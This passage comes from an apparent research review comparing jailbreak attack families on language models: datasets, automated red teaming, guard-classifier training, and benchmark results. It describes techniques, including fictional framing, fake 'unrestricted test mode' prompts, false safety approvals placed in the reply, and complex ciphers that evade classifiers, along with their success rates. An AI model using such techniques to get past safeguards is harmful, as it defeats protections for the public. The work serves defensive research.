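It also shows how much the generated attacks depend on the starting examples. The model invented attacks with three encodings that were not among the original 22, and Doumbouya and colleagues think encodings already there, such as Base64, suggested them. The mix of transformations varied with the model under attack, and the best attacks on one model were rarely as effective on the others. A training set built by attacking one model may therefore cover the wrong techniques for another.

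*The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger, more recent dataset of 114,000 prompts, made by applying 912 sets of tactics to 125 harmful requests. The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Its tactics come from a sample of WildJailbreak, so it has the same gaps, and the two datasets are not independent evidence about which attacks are common.

Their labels divide the prompts into 14 kinds of cybercrime, such as phishing and malware. Every version of a request has the same label, so the labels can't be used to count attack families, although the dataset does record which tactics went into each prompt. Hossain and colleagues kept 24,220 prompts, about a fifth of the total, to train models that write jailbreaks. They chose prompts with a formula that favors those close to the original request that don't sound openly harmful. The formula does not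 account for whether any model complied, so 24,220 is not a count of successful attacks.

### What guard classifiers learn from

Developers of open guard classifiers often describe their training data, but seldom in enough detail to show which attacks it covers. For JavelinGuard, Datta and Rajasekar began with public attack collections, then added attacks written by a model and prompts that scripts had altered, for example by swapping parts of the text. Human annotators wrote borderline cases of the kind that cause false alarms. The set has 120,021 examples, of which 75,250 are harmless.

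This training mix looks the most like what the hypothesis predicts of those described here, because scripts produced some of the attacks and people were not mainly employed to write persuasive ones. But the public collections include semantic attacks from PAIR, and a model wrote more attacks. Without a count for each family, we can't tell which kind is most common.

The test results show that familiar attacks are easier to catch. The strongest version of JavelinGuard caught almost every prompt from Garak, a testing tool that also supplied some of the training data. On BIPIA, a small benchmark of instructions hidden in documents and other outside content, it missed 13% of attacks and raised false alarms on 22% of harmless examples.

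*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the AI Security Lab at Ant Group, describes a classifier that protects AI agents, which can run code and use other software. Its developers took a much more systematic approach, starting with a list of 185 risks, 160 in what users send and 25 in what the agent produces. They gave each risk's definition to 74 open models and asked for pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless but similar in wording. The models then wrote variations on these examples, and the developers kept about 1,000 examples per risk, balanced across the models that wrote them.

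A separate model labeled the examples, and the developers discarded those on which it disagreed with the model that wrote them. After translation into other languages, the examples went through the same check, and then a larger model reviewed them. Encodings and semantic attacks went through the same process, so the fact that encoding an example does not change its label did not reduce the developers' checking work.

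In this method, the number of examples in a family depends mainly on how many definitions the family has and how many examples pass the checks. The cost of generating examples has little influence on the balance between families, which counts against claim 3. A family that no one defined would still be missing, however cheap its examples were to generate. Rainbow Teaming, an automated method that searches a grid of attack styles and kinds of harm, has a similar limitation.

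The final set of user prompts has 935,405 examples. Of these, 106,265 are labeled as prompt injection or jailbreaks, a category that includes both encodings and context manipulation. Much of the total comes from translation, since each English example could also appear in Chinese and one other language, so the number of independent attacks is probably closer to a third of 106,265.

The developers left out attacks that build up over a conversation because they wanted a fast filter that could judge each message by itself, without storing the conversation. They did not leave them out because examples were expensive to produce. No amount of training data would let the classifier detect these attacks, because it never receives the earlier turns.

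| Dataset | Size | Who or what produced it | Attack families |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* | About 262,000 prompts, including 82,728 jailbreaks | Models, using tactics from real users | Mainly semantic, with several tactics stacked; single messages only |
| h4rm3l, from Doumbouya and colleagues | 15,891 attacks | A program and a model, starting from 22 published attacks | Encodings, translation, role-play and persuasion, often stacked |
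| *The Art of the Jailbreak*, from Hossain and colleagues | 114,000 prompts | An automated process, using tactics from WildJailbreak | Similar to WildJailbreak; labels record only the kind of cybercrime |
| JavelinGuard training set, from Datta and Rajasekar | 120,021 prompts, including 75,250 harmless ones | People, scripts and models | Mixed, with no count by family |
| *SingGuard-NSFA* training set for user prompts | 935,405 prompts, including 106,265 injections or jailbreaks | 74 models, working from written definitions | Mixed, including encodings; single messages only |

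Only three of these five datasets are for training defenses. Doumbouya and colleagues built theirs mainly to test models, and Hossain and colleagues used theirs to train attackers. None of the five is known to concentrate on encodings. The clearest gap they share is in conversations that gradually build up to an attack, which at least three of the datasets exclude by design. The hypothesis is therefore better supported for these conversations than for semantic attacks.

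### What the large developers disclose

None of this shows what data companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use. In 2024, *WildTeaming at Scale* reported that safety training data was closed for all frontier models, even those with publicly downloadable weights. Some specialist security companies also keep such information secret. Datta and Rajasekar note that the training data and design of LakeraGuard, a commercial guard classifier, are undisclosed.

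Anthropic has released more than most developers. In 2022 it published transcripts of people trying to make its models misbehave, and it has since described how it generated synthetic attacks to train classifiers. A coverage analysis needs tags that record which techniques the attackers used, but according to Giarrusso and colleagues, the 2022 release left them out.

Private data may cover semantic attacks better than public data, though the evidence is indirect. WildTeaming tested its semantic attacks on a range of models, and those trained on private data, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, resisted clearly better than those trained on public data, such as Vicuna and Tulu 2. But the companies that used private data may also have used more data or better training methods. Wei and colleagues inferred that Claude v1.3 had role-play training, which is another hint that private data covers semantic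 attacks.

The report of closed training data is from 2024, and companies may have disclosed more since then, for instance in the system cards they publish with new models. To test claim 1, outsiders would need the number of examples in each attack family, the share that people wrote, and a measure of how similar the examples are. Companies could publish all three without releasing any prompts.

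## Why does automated red teaming keep finding the same kinds of attack?

A developer can also collect training examples by attacking its own model and keeping the attacks that work. Automated red teaming uses a program or another model as the attacker, which can try thousands of prompts overnight. The successful prompts tend to look alike because the usual training method rewards the attacker only for success, not for trying something new.

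### How an attacker model learns

The basic method comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer for harm. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as a reward, making the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored high, and the process repeats.

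Perez and colleagues used a language model to write questions that would make a 280-billion-parameter chatbot say something offensive. Before reinforcement learning, the model generated 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Afterward, more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

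The arithmetic of the reward explains why. If p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and r(x) is the score that x earns, then

average reward = sum of p(x) × r(x) over all prompts

An automated attacker trained to maximize its average success rate does best by always using its most successful prompt. Suppose one fictional framing works 60% of the time and one appeal to authority works 50% of the time. An attacker that uses both equally succeeds 55% of the time, and one that uses only the fictional framing succeeds 60% of the time. Training therefore teaches the attacker to stop using the appeal to authority, although a defender would want examples of both.

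Perez and colleagues knew about this risk and added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, write the usual objective as

average reward − λ × D

where D measures how far the attacker's choice of prompts has moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker that does best on this objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

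p₀(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ λ)

where p₀ is the original model's probability. If the original model used the two framings equally often, then with λ = 0.1 the trained attacker uses the fiction 2.7 times as often as the appeal to authority. With λ = 0.01, it uses the fiction about 22,000 times as often. A ten-point difference in success is then enough to make the weaker framing disappear.

A stronger penalty preserves variety but makes attacks succeed less often. When Perez and colleagues raised their penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as varied, and about as likely to draw offensive replies, as questions written by paid workers. The formula also leaves out the fact that, in real training, the attacker learns only from prompts it tries. Once a tactic has become rare, training has few chances to reward it, even if the target later becomes vulnerable to it.

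### Diversity collapse during training

Diversity collapse is the tendency of an automated attacker to settle on a few successful patterns. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked it through three training runs, after other researchers had reported it in a similar setup. In each run, a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender trained against each other, and the attacker was rewarded only for success. After each of its 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests it had not trained on. Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request.

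By the end, that distance had fallen by 37% to 39%, and the share of first attempts that worked on the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied before they narrowed, with the distance peaking at 41% and 66% above its starting point.

Some of the decline in variety reflects length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the decline was 28% to 32%, with wider margins of error. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing that variety had fallen, which may make the result look more certain than it is. Without a run against a fixed defender, the experiment can't show whether training the two models together made the decline worse.

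The kinds of attack that survived are more surprising. A program sorted the successful attacks by comparing each one with short descriptions of seven families:

| Attack family | Before training (20 successes) | First three batches of each run (541 successes) | Last three batches of each run (5,616 successes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 0% | 14% | 63% |
| Asking for the content in another format | 65% | 53% | 16% |
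| Overriding earlier instructions | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| Innocent-looking backstory | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Role-play | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Obfuscation, including encodings | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Claims of authority | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

A developer who trained a defense on this attacker's final output would have many attacks framed as hypothetical stories and almost none that use encodings, which is the opposite of what claim 1 predicts. The starting figures are weak, since 5% of 20 successes is a single attack, and nobody checked the program's labels by hand. But the last column is based on thousands of attacks, and hypothetical framing became more common among both short and long attacks.

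The runs also ended with different mixes of attacks. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another, where innocent-looking backstories were almost as common. So the kinds of attack that a training set covers may depend partly on chance, and a developer who runs an attacker only once would not notice.

### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to reward the attacker for prompts unlike earlier ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds such a reward to the method of Perez and colleagues. Wang and colleagues explain that these rewards usually compare the wording of prompts or their embeddings. Liu, Li and colleagues write in *STAR* (2026) that most methods that search directly through text still tend to produce prompts with similar meanings.

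Embeddings are a poor guide to tactics because they mostly reflect the topic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this using attacks on 50 harmful requests. With one embedding model and one list of tactics, attacks with the same request and tactic had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the tactic lowered it only to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. For every combination of embedding model and tactic list, changing the request had at least twice as much effect as changing the tactic. An attacker can therefore earn a novelty reward by reusing a story and changing the crime from burglary to fraud. Tava's measurement avoids this because it compares only attacks on the same request.

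Novelty rewards can also disrupt training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained an attacker to pursue any goal described to it in words. The best version trained without a novelty reward succeeded on 85% of attempts at goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On goals it had never seen, the rates were 29% and 21%. The trained models' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

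The researchers then rewarded the attacker for producing attacks unlike the untrained model's. In one setup, this slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on unfamiliar ones, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. When they added the same reward to their best setup, training failed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded, even on familiar goals. They could not explain the failure, and every result comes from a single run, so developers can't infer much from either outcome about what to expect.

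Their attackers may have kept most of their variety simply because the instructions varied. Each instruction contained a specific example of the goal and a suggested disguise, both written by a larger model, and the attacker usually followed these suggestions.

### Searching a grid of attack styles

A developer can also decide in advance which kinds of attack the search must include. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten attack styles, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At each step, the program picks a prompt and a different cell, favoring cells whose current prompts work badly. A model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the target model answers it. A judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

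A prompt can be replaced only by another in its own cell of the grid, so a very successful role-play prompt can't displace a mediocre one that relies on misspelling. Moving prompts between cells also helps, since a version that improved each cell separately found fewer successful attacks. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked on two other open models. GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with people on 81% of a sample, close to the 83% agreement between people. Samvelyan and colleagues also found that training a model on the prompts made it more resistant to attacks it had not seen and to further rounds of the same search.

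As with *SingGuard-NSFA*, a predefined list sets the balance between attack families, and how easy each family is to generate has little effect on it. Misspellings, role-play and false claims of authority each get ten cells. But ten cells hold only ten prompts, which is very little variety for a style as broad as role-play. *RainbowPlus* (2025) addresses this by letting each cell keep every prompt that passes a quality threshold.

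Wang and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a grid of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Four attacker models divide the styles among themselves. Judge models score how likely it is that the answer is harmful, that it involves the requested kind of harm, and that the prompt is in the requested style. The reward for an attack is the product of these three scores, so an attacker that falls back on its most successful style when asked for another receives almost no reward.

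On three open models, this method filled 96% to 98% of the cells. The best of the other trained attackers filled 74% to 80%, and Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66%. A filled cell may not contain a working attack, however. The average harm score in the filled cells ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1, depending on the model. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, their method still beat the other trained attackers.

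The low figures for Rainbow Teaming are odd, since the original version filled its whole grid. One possible reason is that Samvelyan and colleagues filed each prompt under the style they had told the rewriting model to use, without checking that the result was in that style. If some of those prompts were in other styles, the original grid was less varied than it looked.

The 11 styles that Wang and colleagues used include misspellings but no ciphers. Their attackers write only one-line questions, so the design again excludes attacks that build up over a conversation.

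### Many attacks, less variety

Automated attackers can now mass-produce those conversations too. Song and colleagues trained an attacker that writes all the user's messages before the conversation starts, in about 0.05 seconds on their own hardware. Earlier methods that steer a conversation as it happens took up to 7.6 seconds and needed many calls to other models.

Song and colleagues trained their attacker only against a small Llama model, but its attacks also worked on larger commercial models. On one set of harmful requests, 28% of first attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, and 71% of requests got a harmful answer within ten attempts. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 4% and 20%. Excluding computing, each training run cost about $24 for judging and reward calculations, or about a quarter of a cent per attack if spread over 10,000 attacks.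 Writing the attacks is no longer the expensive part, though a developer would still have to run the conversations on its own model and judge the results.

Getting varied attacks required a more elaborate reward. Song and colleagues rewarded the attacker for tactics it had rarely used in its other attempts, and for differences in content, measured after removing the topic from the embeddings. Attacks earned these rewards only if they were reasonably effective. Without that condition, the attacks were more varied, but first-attempt success fell from 67% to 41%.

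To count tactics, the researchers used a separate list of 397 skills from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, the analysis of 32 attack papers. For the same number of successful attacks, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of these skills as the strongest earlier attacker, which had been trained only to succeed. The skills that worked most often differed between target models, so an attacker that uses few skills could make one model look safer than another by missing its weak points. The new attacker is also limited, because it is rewarded for using neglected tactics only if they are on a fixed list.

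Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, provide enough figures to compare the price of success with the price of variety. They used about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics from WildTeaming, which combines them at random. Their own method learns from earlier results which combinations to try next. One version explores widely, and the other concentrates on what has worked. Each made 10,000 attempts on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

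| How the method chose combinations | Successes | Different requests that succeeded | Different tactics that succeeded | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.26 |
| Learned, exploring widely | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.27 |
| Learned, concentrating on successes | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.35 |

Each experiment took 100 to 120 GPU hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, each success cost about 25 cents with random choice and 5 cents with the concentrating version. The lower of the budget model's two semantic prices is also 5 cents, so that price was realistic, at least for an open model of this kind. But the concentrating version reduced the cost per distinct successful request only from about 25 cents to 21. The version that explored widely reduced it to about 17 cents, although each of its successes cost nearly three times as much as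 the concentrating version's.

The concentrating version narrowed its choice of requests much more than its choice of tactics. Since embeddings mostly reflect topic, its higher similarity score probably also comes from the requests. The number of different tactics overstates their variety, though, because many tactics on the list are closely related. Zymet and colleagues grouped the exploring version's successful tactics by meaning and found only nine families. They used Llama Guard 2 to judge success, and they acknowledge that it may have made mistakes in both directions.

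Semantic attacks, including ones that build up over a conversation, are now easy to generate in bulk. Variety, which the budget model represents with k, is still hard to produce, so the hypothesis should now be about a shortage of variety rather than of semantic attacks.

### People compared with automation

Human attackers might supply the variety that automated red teaming lacks. The largest comparison of the two, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), uses data from Crucible, a site run by the security company Dreadnode. It analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 AI hacking challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Most of the challenges involve getting a model to reveal a secret or misuse a tool, so they test related skills more than jailbreaking itself.

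Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. These rates count all of a user's attempts at a challenge as one case. Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded. More than half of the 347 automated cases also involved some manual work. These mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for fully automated ones.

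Automation was rare, and the people who chose it were probably not typical. It accounted for 347 cases, about 5.2% of all pairings of a user with a challenge, although Mulla and colleagues describe 5.2% as the share of users who automated. Someone who writes a program to attack a challenge is likely to be more skilled and determined than someone who types a few messages and leaves. The classification method strengthens the link between automation and determination, because it began by labeling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. But people also have more reason to automate when a challenge is hard, which would bias automation's success rate downward.

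The number of attempts matters even more. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and 472 attempts almost always would. Real challenges vary too much in difficulty for this calculation to predict results, but it shows that the number of attempts alone could produce a larger gap than the one observed. So the comparison doesn't show that an automated attempt is better than a manual one.

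When people working by hand succeeded, they were usually quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues suggest that intuition helps with creative tasks. Selection could again explain the difference, because people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in a minute. The examples also don't fit the creative explanation neatly. People were 6.7 times faster on one challenge that the paper classes as systematic exploration, which ought to favor a program.

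The study doesn't measure how varied the attacks were, but two of its examples show different ways of searching. An automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small variations on the same idea, while a person working by hand succeeded on the 12th by disguising the request as part of a game. Perez and colleagues found more direct evidence that people and programs find different attacks. Of the questions people wrote to provoke the chatbot, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the trained automated attackers. The automated attackers were better at finding innocent-sounding questions that drew an offensive reply.

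## Do current models resist encodings better than attacks that work through meaning?

Current models mostly resist familiar encodings better than role-play and misleading framings, so claim 2 has some support. But the size of the difference depends on the grader and on which attacks count as encodings, and there are exceptions. Unfamiliar ciphers still get past some defenses, and the two best-protected models in a July 2026 test resisted every kind of attack in it.

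A fair comparison between attack families would use the same requests and grader, and would also allow equal effort and an equal number of tries for each family. Few studies do this. If a skilled person spends an hour on a persuasive conversation and a script applies one cipher once, the conversation will probably do better even if the model is equally vulnerable to both.

### Eleven attacks on eight open models

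The MLCommons benchmark comes fairly close to comparing families of attack under the same conditions. Maple and colleagues wrote plain and disguised versions of 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent them to eight models that anyone can download. Every attempt was a single message, and the same automated grader judged all the answers.

The effort behind each attack is harder to judge, because nobody measured how much work it originally took to invent. The attacks came from published research, practitioners and community submissions. The researchers tuned each one by trying a range of settings on about 15 other requests and keeping the settings that worked best on three models.

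The classification has four families, which divide into eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms. Each attack goes into the one category that matches its main mechanism. These are the average rates for the main categories:

| Category | How the attacks work | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | Give the model a character or a ready-made scenario | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | Put the request inside a structured format | 32.8% |
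| Encoding and Unicode tricks | Change how the text is written | 12.0–14.9% |
| Direct override | Tell the model to ignore its rules | 12.0–14.9% |
| Perturbation (two categories) | Add typos, reword the request or attach reusable text | 12.0–14.9% |
| No attack | Ask plainly | 11.08% |

Encodings raised the rate by less than four points and role-play raised it by nearly 25, which is the order claim 2 predicts. But direct overrides also use ordinary language, and they were about as ineffective as encodings, so an attack evidently needs more than ordinary language to succeed. Role-play templates are also easy to generate, so their success fits claim 2 but fits poorly with claim 3.

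How well encodings did depends on whether they include wrappers, which disguise requests as structured data. The taxonomy behind the benchmark, by Maple and colleagues, groups wrappers with ciphers as "encoding abuse," while *SoK* classifies them separately from encodings. If the two MLCommons categories had equal weight, the average for the whole family would be between 22% and 24%, which would make encodings look like a serious weakness. But ciphers and character tricks alone did only slightly better than plain requests.

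The models also differed widely. Attacks raised the rate of harmful answers by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but by only 7.57 points on average across all eight, so the average change for the five larger models must have been close to zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer harmful answers under attack than to plain requests.

Maple and colleagues offer three explanations for these negative gaps: the model may have failed to understand the disguised request, the grader may have failed to understand a disguised answer, or the model may have recognized the disguise and refused because of it. Their data can't distinguish between these. Only the last would be real protection, and it might be as shallow as Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play, which also blocked a harmless request. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises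 would reveal this problem, which Maple and colleagues say they may test for in future.

MLCommons withholds each model's results by attack category, partly because the grader's errors are too large to support them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the attack categories rank in the same order on the larger models as on the smaller ones. Role-play probably worked on some of the larger models, though. If it had never worked on any of the five, it would have had to work 95% of the time on the three smaller ones to produce the average of 35.7%.

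The grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers in the human-labeled sample, but it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share in the main test, perhaps because more of the answers there were plain refusals. Had the share been the same, at least 37.9% of all answers would have counted as harmful, which is more than the rate for any category in the table. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the category figures. Stories are also hard to grade, so part of role-play's lead could be grading error.

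MLCommons left out its only attack for "content framing and deception" because of a grading problem, so its benchmark has no figure for framing, one of the main kinds of semantic attack. It also has no figure for attacks that build up over a conversation, because it tests only single messages.

### Fixed disguises on three commercial models

A smaller experiment provides some of the missing evidence on framing. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. They applied up to 13 fixed techniques to each of 81 harmful requests, using each technique once and not refining prompts that failed. Effort, number of tries and grader were all close to equal for the two families of attack, so this is the cleanest comparison of them on commercial models discussed here.

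The grader sorted answers into four levels: refusal (0), a partial leak (1), a leak of most of the requested information (2), and full compliance (3). The usual attack success rate counts only level 3. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also calculated a weighted rate:

weighted rate = average of (level ÷ 3) over all answers

The table gives the share of full compliance first and the weighted rate second.

| Change to the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
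|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
| Disguised wording | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Legitimate-sounding purpose | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Purpose plus an unusual answer format | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| Purpose plus a reversed question | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

"Disguised wording" covers three techniques: swapping letters for similar-looking symbols, splitting the request into pieces, and using euphemisms. The first two had slightly lower weighted rates than the plain request on all three models. Only euphemisms, which work through meaning, had higher weighted rates than the plain request, at 15% to 34%.

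Dhahbi and Thimmaraju read the answers and found that the models had recognized the tricks, not simply failed to read the disguised text. Claude, for example, noted that the user was trying to get an answer by breaking the request into parts, and then refused. Claim 2 depends on this kind of evidence, which the MLCommons figures can't provide. But the evidence covers only very familiar tricks, none of which was a full cipher. It also shows that mechanical splitting, one of the compositional attacks, can fail badly.

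The evidence that semantic attacks work depends much more on how the answers are scored. Adding a legitimate-sounding purpose raised Claude's weighted rate from 7% to 45%, but full compliance rose only from 2% to 3%. Most of the apparent weakness therefore consists of answers that the grader placed between refusal and full compliance, which might or might not help a criminal.

The grader knew what kind of harm the request involved but did not see the original request, so it could not check whether the answer satisfied it. This matters most for the reversed questions, which ask how to detect or investigate a crime instead of how to commit one. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju argue that a detailed answer on detection can also teach someone how to commit the crime. That is sometimes true, but an honest investigator would also want a good answer about detecting fraud. Their example of full compliance is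 an outline for detecting disinformation campaigns. Some of these successes may therefore reflect the kind of drift that *JailMeter* reported.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the models under test. It agreed with a manual check on 91 of 100 answers. The low rates for simple disguises are more reliable than the high rates for reversed questions, because a refusal is easier to recognize than a subtle leak.

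### Rewording and longer conversations

The reported differences between attack families are much larger when people had time to work on an attack. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time. The result is historically important because those defenses had seemed to almost solve the problem on the usual tests. But the attackers were people instead of programs, had several messages instead of one, and could react to what the model said. Effort and the number of tries weren't equal either, so the gap doesn't show how much of the success came from working through meaning.

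Rewording can work without a long conversation. Addepalli and colleagues, also in 2024, found that natural rewordings of harmful requests defeated GPT-4o even though the prompts did not look like jailbreaks. This shows a weakness in how refusals generalize across wordings. It doesn't show that encodings would have done worse with the same number of tries, and a reworded prompt may no longer ask for the same harmful thing.

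*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) compares inputs that have the same meaning but different structures, so a change in what the user wants can't explain a difference in the model's behavior. This comparison doesn't fit the hypothesis's division between encodings and attacks that work through meaning, because a model can understand every word of a request and still respond differently depending on how the user arranges it. The paper proposes a guardrail that rewrites an input into a simpler structure before judging it.

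More recent results show that conversations sometimes succeed less often than single-message attacks. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report from Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared the success rates of the two. Moving from single messages to conversations lowered the rate by 34.74 points for Amazon's Nova Lite and raised it by 55.25 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some models resisted conversations better even though a conversation gives the attacker more chances. One possible reason is that a longer exchange also gives the model more evidence of what the user is after.

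Cisco concludes that a model's resistance to attacks in single messages poorly predicts its resistance in conversations. If so, neither the MLCommons results nor those of Dhahbi and Thimmaraju can settle whether models are vulnerable to attacks that build up over a conversation. That vulnerability seems to differ from model to model, and a general claim that models resist encodings but not conversations would be wrong for some of them.

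### Why experienced attackers still use ciphers

If models resisted encodings well, skilled attackers should have stopped using them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, provide some evidence that they haven't. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks to study how much each one reduces a model's usefulness. Their catalogue breaks down as follows:

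| Source | Jailbreaks | Based on a cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to report jailbreaks | 15 | 11 |
| Expert testers at the UK and US government AI institutes | 5 | 3 |
| Published research and public posts | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 19 |

People experienced in attacking deployed systems produced most of the jailbreaks, and most of theirs used ciphers. The Italian students described earlier used encodings in only about 10% of conversations. Attackers with more skill and a stronger incentive may find ciphers more useful than casual users do.

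However, 19 out of 28 is a poor measure of what works, because Zhu and colleagues chose the set for broad coverage, not as a random sample of attempts or successes. Every jailbreak in it inserts a question into a template, with an encoding step if needed, and none requires a model to write it. The set therefore leaves out persuasion tailored to each request and conversations that adapt to the model's replies, so encodings will make up a larger share of it than of the attacks people actually use.

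Many of these jailbreaks targeted Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which include guard classifiers. An attacker must get past both the classifier and the main model, so a cipher that gets past the classifier can help even if the main model would refuse the decoded request. The popularity of ciphers among these attackers may therefore reflect weak classifiers more than weak refusal training. Wei and colleagues had predicted this problem for any classifier less capable than the model it protects.

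Thirteen of the 19 cipher attacks also used another technique, such as a persona, misleading instructions or a disguised form of answer. These stacked transformations are often part encoding and part semantic, and a success would not show which part was responsible. Skilled attackers evidently use the two families together, although the hypothesis treats them as alternatives.

Zhu and colleagues also tested 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's current classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests and three Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it. The exceptions include some elaborate custom ciphers, which evaded the classifier on 52% to 92% of requests but reduced the model's accuracy on science questions by about a third. An attack in ordinary language, which presented the request as part of an official exercise, evaded it on 84% of requests with two of the models and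 reduced their accuracy by only 10% to 14%. An attack that a program had optimized against the classifier evaded it on 92% to 100% of requests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

These figures compare attacks using the same requests and the same classifier, but they don't control for the effort that went into inventing each attack. They also measure evasion rather than harm, since an exchange counts as a success if the classifier lets it through, even if the model refused or gave a useless answer.

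### Familiar ciphers and new ones

Zhu and colleagues name only complex ciphers among the encodings that evaded the classifier. The set also included familiar encodings such as Base64 and Morse code, which presumably failed to evade it. The important difference may therefore be between familiar and unfamiliar attacks rather than between encodings and semantic attacks. A developer can easily generate a million examples in every cipher it has thought of, but none in a cipher that hasn't been invented yet. If training on known ciphers doesn't help with new ones, these examples protect only against the ciphers the developer already knows.

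The evasion results don't prove this explanation. The successful ciphers were more complicated as well as less familiar, so the classifier may have been unable to decode them. Training on more examples would help if the problem was unfamiliarity, but ciphers that are too hard to decode would require a more capable classifier. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing familiar and newly invented ciphers that are equally hard to decode.

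Difficulty of decoding also affects the main model, but it affects stronger models less, which favors attackers. Zhu and colleagues gave jailbroken models harmless biology questions and measured how much accuracy they lost. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. On one difficult science test, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79), and Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not.

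A weak model's resistance to a cipher may therefore be temporary. A developer that mistakes poor decoding for good refusal training will lose that protection when it releases a more capable model. Zhu and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, though, and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

### An old jailbreak on a new model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how misleading an average over a fixed list of attacks can be. It was one of the three models in the MLCommons benchmark that gave fewer harmful answers under attack than without one. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, got a very different result. Their organization, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested the model on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but three simple attacks succeeded almost every time:

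| Kind of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending that the model is in an unrestricted test mode | 100% | 15 minutes |
| Claiming special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Inserting a false safety approval at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The attack that took 15 minutes was a jailbreak that people had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on the new model without changes. A developer could have added it to the training set with almost no effort. Neither the difficulty of generating examples nor the attack's novelty easily explains why it still worked. DeepSeek may not have trained against it, or the training may not have worked.

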